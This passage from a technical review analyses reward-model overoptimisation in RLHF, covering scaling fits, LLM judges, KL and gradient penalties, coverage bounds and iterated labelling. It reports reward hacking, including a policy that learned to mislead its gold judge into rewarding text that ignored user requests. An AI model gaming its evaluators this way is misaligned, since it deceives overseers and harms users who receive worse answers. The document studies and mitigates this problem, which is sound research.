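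Win rates first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the best results came after only a quarter of a pass over the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in $K$. Their best-of-N formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted them about as well, so we cannot tell from these data which formula is right.

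Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that appear in no comparison. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which are equally likely at the start, and the data contain two contradictory labels, one for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss is smallest whenever A and B remain equally likely, so the policy could give each a probability of 50%, or it could split a tiny probability equally between them and give the rest to C, about which the data contain no information.

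### Language models as judges

In many recent training runs, the learned reward is a score from a language model that judges each response, often against a rubric (a list of criteria for that prompt). In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they graded its answers to separate test questions with both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

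Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge would shift that judge's curve but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. When they removed a random half of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no shortcut earned a reward every time, the decline on science questions shrank from 21.5 to 16.4 points, while the peaks hardly changed.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a judge's errors change during training. On the starting policy's answers to medical questions, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of three stronger judges on 83% of criteria and wrongly marked 10% as met. Of the criteria that it newly marked as met during training, all three stronger judges rejected 39% early on and 65% later. These two figures can be compared with each other but not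 with the 10%, which has a different denominator. When the training judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which had agreed with the stronger judges on 92% of criteria, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The effect also appeared on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical questions. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training, so the better judge at least postponed the decline. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports a later and higher peak with a larger judge. However, true reward eventually fell with every judge that scored answers without reasoning first, at sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

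### Does a KL penalty help?

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. Policies trained with and without the penalty had the same true reward at any given KL divergence, and the penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. At the same divergence, the penalised policies had a higher learned reward, so their learned reward overstated their true reward by more. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could depend heavily on the training settings.

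Stopping early helps if training would otherwise run past the peak in true reward. This could explain why *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that raising the penalty strength from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned reward but improved the win rate. It could also explain why *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that PPO against an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one.

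A more demanding comparison allows the unpenalised run to stop early too. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions. They chose when to stop each run by its win rate during training. The table gives win rates against reference answers. GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the preference labels and the final judgements.

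| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with a moving reference | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty helped at every size, even though all the runs could stop early. This is evidence against the finding that a penalty is only a form of early stopping. However, the penalised runs had an advantage, because Ackermann and colleagues tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the best.

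The gradient penalty did better still. It lowers the objective when a small change in the policy's weights would sharply change the average learned reward. The idea is that true reward varies smoothly between similar responses, so a sharp peak in the learned reward is probably an error. The penalty gives no protection against an error spread over a broad, flat region. The supporting theory covers continuous actions rather than text.

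How much a KL penalty helps also depends on how accurate the reward is. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths with a small language model as the judge. The model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. When a rule checked the answers instead, a KL penalty made no difference at this size and reduced a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with judges that did not reason, a KL penalty did not prevent the fall in true reward.

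### A law for data and divergence together

Gao and colleagues described how true reward depends on KL divergence but not how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues include both in their limit on the gain in true reward, which appeared earlier. For $M$ comparisons, independent true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma_*$ and a share $p$ of responses suitable for any given prompt, the limit is

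$$\sigma_*\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ follows from the entropy inequality. For the part with $M$, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain is therefore at most the average of $Z$, the largest amount by which any suitable response in the data exceeds the mean reward (or zero if none does). On average, at most $2pM$ responses in the data are suitable. For any $t>0$, replacing the maximum by a sum over them gives

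$$\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]\le\ln(1+2pM)+\frac{t^2\sigma_*^2}{2}.$$

By Jensen's inequality, $t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]$ is at most the left-hand side, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma_*^2}{2},$$

and the best choice of $t$ makes the right-hand side $\sigma_*\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$.

The upper limit is nearly achievable. A developer could pick about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair to learn their complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy then favours the best-ranked suitable response as far as the divergence limit allows. When both $K$ and the data are large, this gains about $\sigma_*\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. Since $\ln\sqrt M$ is half of $\ln M$, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the upper limit. For large datasets, random label errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model don't change this conclusion.

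Extra data therefore bring gradually smaller gains. If $p$ is 0.001, doubling the dataset from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only 5%.

In this model, KL divergence beyond about $\ln(pM)$ does not raise true reward, but it need not lower it. If the learned reward of each response is its expected true reward given the data, then any policy's average learned and true rewards are equal, and true reward levels off instead of falling. A lack of data alone therefore can't explain the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves. The learned rewards must also differ from the expected true rewards given the data.

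The independence assumption is very strong. It means that a label on one answer gives no information about another, however similar. This rules out the generalisation that makes reward models useful, as in the earlier example with a linear reward, where comparisons of short answers were enough to score answers of 2,000 words.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts from a fixed language model, applied best-of-N and recorded the highest average true reward at any N.

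For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in peak true reward, compared with 99.0% for a line in $\ln M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The results clearly rule out the two faster growth laws but barely distinguish $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$, because $\sqrt{\ln M}$ departs from a straight line in $\ln M$ by only about 4% of its total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noisy labels, $\ln M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest model. However, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better for the two larger reward models when the labels were noiseless.

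The good fit is weaker support for the theory than it seems. The test prompts were new, so none of the responses to them appeared in any comparison. Taken literally, the theory then predicts no gain, and the reward models' entire gain came from generalisation that the theory rules out. The law may still describe real reward models if its independent units are kinds of response instead of single responses, but then there is no direct measurement of $p$. The fitted lines also have a free slope and intercept, so they test only the shape of the law. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so they increased $M$ only by adding prompts. Adding comparisons for the same prompts instead might give a different curve.

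Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They used best-of-N and also reweighted the 8,192 responses to each prompt as an ideal KL penalty would, with similar results. Neither method can reach behaviour outside that sample, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually move beyond it. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

### The bounds beside the curves

The coverage bound $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ limits how much the learned reward overestimates a policy's true reward, and $\sqrt C$ is at least $e^{K/2}$. At $K = 10$ nats, the largest divergence in the best-of-N experiments of Gao and colleagues, $\sqrt C$ is at least 148. With a reward error of only 0.1 standard deviations, the bound is then at least 14.8 standard deviations. If true reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, no policy at 10 nats can average more than $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5, standard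 deviations above or below its mean under that policy, so the coverage bound is uninformative. At 2 nats, with the same reward error, the bound can be as low as 0.27 standard deviations, which would be informative.

For best-of-N, we can calculate $C$ exactly if no two responses have the same score. A response that scores higher than a share $u$ of the others has a density ratio of $Nu^{N-1}$, and the mean square of this ratio is $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about $N/2$. The next table assumes a reward error of 0.1 and a normally distributed learned reward with a standard deviation of 1. The guaranteed gain is the learned gain minus the coverage bound.

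| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in learned reward | Coverage bound | Guaranteed gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 17.3 | None |

The guarantee also rises and falls, and it disappears near N = 2,400. With a reward error of 0.5, it never exceeds 0.4 and disappears near N = 35. But its peak doesn't predict where true reward peaks, because the bound grows as $\sqrt N$ for every reward model with the same error, including one whose errors do no harm. In Huang and colleagues' tests, for example, best-of-8,192 with a strong reward model still greatly improved accuracy.

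The bound is loose because it allows for the worst possible placement of the errors. Optimisation increases over-rating by exactly $\sqrt{C-1}$ times the standard deviation of the error times the correlation between the error and the density ratio, and the bound allows this correlation to be 1. For best-of-60,000, a correlation of 1 would require nearly all the error to be on the few highest-scoring responses in every 60,000. If the error is instead normally distributed, and best-of-60,000 selects on the error alone, which is the worst possible selection rule, the correlation is only 0.025. The chosen responses are then overrated by 4.3 standard deviations of the error, compared with 173 under the bound.

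The KL bound, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, is much closer for normal errors, at 4.5 standard deviations. Its weakness is again that it holds $\sigma$ constant. Gao and colleagues found that the learned reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to $d$, while their best-of-N formula for true reward contains the term $-\beta d^2$. Over-rating therefore grows faster than $d$, but the KL bound with a fixed $\sigma$ grows only in proportion to $d$.

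In the earlier illustration with $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.16$, suppose the learned reward rises by exactly $d$. Over-rating is then 0.60 at 2 nats, which is consistent with a $\sigma$ of 0.30. A developer who assumed this value would expect over-rating of at most 1.35 at 10 nats, but it is 2.23, so $\sigma$ must be at least 0.50. A KL bound based on measurements made early in optimisation can therefore be too low later.

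The fitted curves describe an average over prompts, for reward models whose errors arose from ordinary training rather than being placed where they would do the most damage. The experiments therefore show that the worst case did not occur with these reward models and optimisers, but they give no reason to think it is impossible. Gao and colleagues expected their formulas to fail once policies could actively manipulate the reward model, and thought their own policies were too weak to do so.

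### What a gold model cannot show

Policies have since learned to manipulate judges. Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its reasoning and scores. When policies were optimised against these smaller judges, their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, without the usual fall. The researchers read the responses and found that the Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to mislead the gold judge into giving high scores to text that did not do what the user had asked. The same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A gold score can therefore keep rising while response quality collapses, and a curve fitted to the first 700 steps would not have predicted the jump.

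This is most likely when the gold model and the learned reward model share weaknesses. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both had the same architecture, and the learned model was smaller and trained only on the gold model's labels. Such an experiment measures how well one model imitates another under optimisation. It leaves out any difference between the gold model and human judgement, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

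That difference can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a policy trained with the stronger judge to the model it started from. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges rating the answers without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content, so even a perfect judge of those criteria would have missed part of the decline in quality.

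*CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies against a reward model that scores images, and measured the results directly from the simulator's state. Overall task success rose during training, but one kind of failure became more common. A test that checks only for a fall in average true reward would have missed this failure.

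## Do new labels from the current policy restore the guarantee?

The most direct remedy for distribution shift is to have raters judge responses sampled from the current policy. Even a small share of these new labels gives a useful bound on reward model error for the policy that produced the responses. The bound holds only if raters judge the new behaviour correctly, and it does not automatically cover the next policy the developer trains.

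### A small share of new labels caps the coverage coefficient

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the labelled responses comes from the current policy $\pi$ and the rest from the reference policy. The labelled data then follow the mixture

$$\mu=\alpha\,\pi+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

Every response has $\mu(y)\ge\alpha\,\pi(y)$, so the density ratio $\pi/\mu$ is at most $1/\alpha$. The coverage coefficient is an average of these ratios and has the same limit. With $\varepsilon_\mu$ for the reward error on the mixture,

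$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le\frac{\varepsilon_\mu}{\sqrt\alpha}.$$

If 10% of the labels are new, $C$ is at most 10, however far the policy has moved. Keeping the over-rating below 0.1 then requires a reward error of at most 0.032 on the mixture. With labels from the reference policy alone, the error would have to be ten times smaller for the maximiser in the rare-error example.

New labels expose the old reward model's mistakes, though they don't improve the model itself. In the rare-error example, its error is 0.032 on reference responses and 0.32 on the mixture, so the developer can see that it needs refitting. The earlier policy that chose a one-in-a-billion behaviour 1% of the time is just as easy to detect, because a sample of 300 of its responses has a 95% chance of including that behaviour.

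With pairwise labels, how the developer pairs the responses also matters. In the rare-error example, a pair is informative only if it contains one bad and one ordinary response. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, 1,000 of them new. If both responses in each new pair come from the maximiser, only about 18 of the 10,000 comparisons would be informative. If the developer instead draws each response independently from the mixture, about 1,800 would be. But comparisons across policies are not enough by themselves. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates a reward model with comparisons between the new and the previous policy's responses, and reports that the reward model became slightly worse when trained only on these comparisons.

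### The policy trained next

After refitting the reward model, the developer optimises against it again, and the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ may exploit errors that $\pi_t$ never reached. The cap of $1/\alpha$ applies only to $\pi_t$. To extend it, let $C_{\text{step}}$ be the coverage coefficient of $\pi_{t+1}$ measured against $\pi_t$. Then

$$\sum_y\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)^2}{\mu(y)}\le\frac1\alpha\sum_y\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)^2}{\pi_t(y)}=\frac{C_{\text{step}}}{\alpha}.$$

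For example, a developer could train each policy to imitate best-of-2 sampling from the previous one, which at most doubles the probability of any response. If new labels make up 10% of the data in each round, the coverage coefficient $C$ never exceeds 20. Even so, after ten rounds a response can be 1,024 times as likely as it was at the start. Limiting the KL divergence of each step would not guarantee a bound on $C$, because $C$ can be huge even when the KL divergence is small.

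*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* shows that repeated labelling can reduce the total number of labels needed. It analyses DPO with a new batch of labelled responses from the latest policy in each round, assuming that the reward is linear in known features and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the batches are large enough, each update gives the policy better coverage of the target, which makes the next batch more informative.

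Let $\eta$ be the required accuracy of the policy's parameters, $R$ a limit on their size, and $C$ a version of the coverage coefficient that compares features. In the worst case, labelling only the starting policy's responses takes on the order of $C/\eta^2$ comparisons. Repeated labelling takes the larger of $R^2/\eta^2$ and $C\ln(R/\eta)$. For $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\eta=0.1$, labelling only the starting policy's responses takes 100,000 comparisons and repeated labelling takes about 3,900, ignoring constants and other logarithms.

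The first batch must still contain roughly $C$ comparisons, so repeated labelling does not make up for a starting policy that almost never produces good responses. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a two-stage method that labels responses from the reference policy and then from an intermediate policy. In its bound, poor coverage adds to the number of labels needed instead of multiplying it.

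### New responses without new labels

Many methods described as online sample new responses but never have them labelled. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain why this still helps. Standard RLHF computes the KL penalty on responses from the policy in training. If the learned reward always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, the final policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta},$$

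because otherwise the reference policy would score better on the penalised objective. The reference data therefore need to cover only the policies within this distance.

DPO applies its penalty only through the responses in the dataset. Suppose the reference policy produces answers A and B but never C, and the penalty strength is 0.1. DPO's implied rewards for A and B can both be within 0.05 of the truth while the policy gives C 39% of its probability. This is possible because lowering both rewards by 0.05 multiplies the probabilities of A and B by $e^{-0.5}$. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the reference data to cover every possible policy.

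They also tested a hybrid that adds to DPO a KL penalty on newly sampled, unlabelled responses. On a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarised Reddit posts, the hybrid raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. But unlabelled responses only restrict where the policy can go and add no information about the true reward. The restriction can also be very loose. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 20 nats, which allows very large density ratios.

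### How much weight should old labels keep?

After several rounds, the developer has labels from several policies and can safely pool them if the class of reward models contains the true reward. With $k$ batches of equal size, the latest policy supplies $1/k$ of the data, so $C$ is at most $k$. The mean squared error should fall roughly in proportion to $1/k$, so the limit on $C\varepsilon^2$ is no higher than with the latest batch alone.

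Pooling can hurt if the reward model is too simple. In the earlier example of a straight-line reward model, labels on lengths between 0 and 1 give a slope of 1, and labels on lengths between 1 and 2 give a slope of −1. The pooled data give a slope of 0, so the reward model predicts the same reward for every length and the optimiser has no direction to follow. Using only the latest labels gives the right direction each time, although the policy will keep overshooting the best length unless its steps are small.

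Ben-David and colleagues derive a bound that weighs these considerations for yes-or-no labels. Suppose there are $m$ labels, a share $\alpha$ of them from the target, and the learner minimises $\omega$ times its error on the target labels plus $1-\omega$ times its error on the source labels. If $h_T$ is the best classifier in the class for the target, the learned classifier $\hat h$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

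$$\mathrm{err}_T(\hat h)\le\mathrm{err}_T(h_T)+4\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2}{\alpha}+\frac{(1-\omega)^2}{1-\alpha}}\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2(m+1))+2\log(8/\delta)}{m}}+2(1-\omega)A.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, and $A$ is half the HΔH-divergence plus $\lambda$ and a sampling term. The middle term is the sampling error, which is smallest at $\omega=\alpha$, where every label has equal weight. The last term is the error added by using labels from a different distribution, and it disappears at $\omega=1$.

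To find the best weight, Ben-David and colleagues approximate the last square root and its constant by $\sqrt{d/m}$. With more than $d/A^2$ target labels, it is best to ignore the source labels, however many there are. In their product-review data, $d=1{,}601$ and $A=0.715$, so the threshold is about 3,130 target labels. Below it, the source labels keep some weight. For 1,000 target and 10,000 source labels, the best $\omega$ is 27%, which makes each target label count 3.8 times as much as a source label. If the domains were closer, with $A=0.1$, the threshold would rise to about 160,000 and each target label would count only 1.3 times as much as a source label.

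In the product-review experiments, the weight that minimised the approximate bound also gave a low test error. A developer with new labels can avoid estimating $A$ by setting some of the labels aside and choosing the weight that gives the lowest error on them.

### Overoptimisation over repeated rounds

The most detailed measurements come from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each round, they used the gold model to label the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, refitted the reward model and trained a policy with PPO. They used eight random seeds for most settings.

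New labels reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. In the first round, the gold score turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive at such distances when each policy restarted from the original fine-tuned model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. In every round, the distributions of learned and gold rewards moved apart again at high KL divergence, as one would expect if new labels improve the reward model only in the region they cover.

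Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, probably mostly because it provided more data. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times as large as the latest batch, and a sample of constant size from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest batch alone. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the newest one, although ensembles came close to pooling when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

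Restarting each policy from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this partly to a loss of variety in its responses, which leaves reinforcement learning with little to select from. Starting from a point between the old and new weights gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs.

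Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeated retraining can also reinforce errors. The policy changes the data used to train the next reward model, but standard training ignores this effect. They derive a correction that, in its simplest form, lowers a response's score in proportion to how much the reward model overrates it, because labelling that response would lower its score in the next round. The practical version estimates overrating from the last change in the reward model. If refitting just lowered a response's score, the model probably still overrates it.

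In a small simulation, the reward model trained only on the latest 50 labelled actions. The standard policy approached the best action and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and using a larger reward model substantially improved the standard method.

They also trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 steps, using another copy of the model as the rater. Excluding ties, the corrected policy beat the standard one in 63% of comparisons when the correction used the rater's preferences, and in 55% when it used only changes in the reward model. The first version had extra label information when it selected responses, so the second is the fairer test. Neither result shows that retraining is worse than keeping the first reward model, because both methods retrained the reward model.

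### When a reward works only for the policy it grew up with

A reward model can become too specialised in the latest policy's behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model and a policy together, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of labelling, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. Longer training improved the first policy but made the new policies worse.

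With the longest training, nearly all the labelled behaviour was good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model then had too few examples of the transition from bad behaviour to good, which a new policy has to learn first. They found no significant effect of this kind in small gridworlds. In one gridworld, however, new policies trained on a single reward model sometimes earned almost nothing. The agent there should stay in one of two rooms, so the first policy supplied little data about the other, and the reward model gave some unfamiliar states spuriously high rewards. With an ensemble of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the first policy.

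This matters for the advice to restart, since a restarted policy begins with behaviour that the latest labels may not cover. Keeping old labels solves that part of the problem, because if they make up a share $1-\alpha$ of the data, the reference policy's coverage coefficient is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$. The failure is not inevitable without them, since restarted policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiments improved over the first round even with only the latest labels.

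### Which behaviour to label first

*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) notes that collecting new labels during training requires frequent human feedback, constant model updates and continuous deployment. Ackermann and colleagues turned to reweighting partly to avoid these demands. Most online methods also rely passively on the policy's own randomness to supply varied responses for labelling, as *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out.

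For each prompt, the method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) samples 16 responses and asks a rater to compare the pair for which 100 small reward heads disagree most about the likely winner. On a question about the sentiment of a comment, it would skip "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." and ask about "positive" against "Neutral." The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated the rater with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched one that used 200,000 labels on the starting policy's responses. The thousandfold reduction in labels they report at a million labels is an extrapolation.

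Asghari and colleagues updated after every batch of 64 labels, but performance still collapsed after a number of batches until they added a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal. The constant changes the policy update, not the reward model, so inaccurate rewards were probably not the only cause of the collapse.

Choosing pairs by disagreement misses errors that every ensemble member shares, as do the ensemble penalties described earlier. It also invalidates the mixture calculation, which requires a fixed share of randomly drawn responses from the current policy. A developer can keep the guarantee by using, say, a tenth of the labels on random responses and the rest on disagreements. The analysis of repeated DPO suggests another split, with half of each batch drawn from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen in advance to cover every direction in the feature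 space. Under its assumptions, two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on coverage.

### When raters misjudge new behaviour

All these methods assume that raters can recognise good behaviour. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) supports this assumption by noting that recognising a good response is usually easier than producing one, as with checking a proof or a program. But Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for people as responses grow more complex. Optimisation makes this problem worse if it favours responses that mislead the rater, as it did for the policy described earlier that learned to fool its gold judge.

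As explained earlier, more labels from the same raters cannot correct such mistakes. If raters overrate the current policy's responses by $b$ on average, and $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$ is the error in predicting the raters' own reward on the mixture, then

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\le\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}}{\sqrt\alpha}+b.$$

With 10% new labels, a fitting error of 0.01 and $b=0.3$, the limit is 0.33. Unlimited labels would lower it only to 0.3. Reducing $b$ requires better judgement. Asghari and colleagues suggest that an AI system could explain why one response is better and a person could check the explanation, but they have not tested this.
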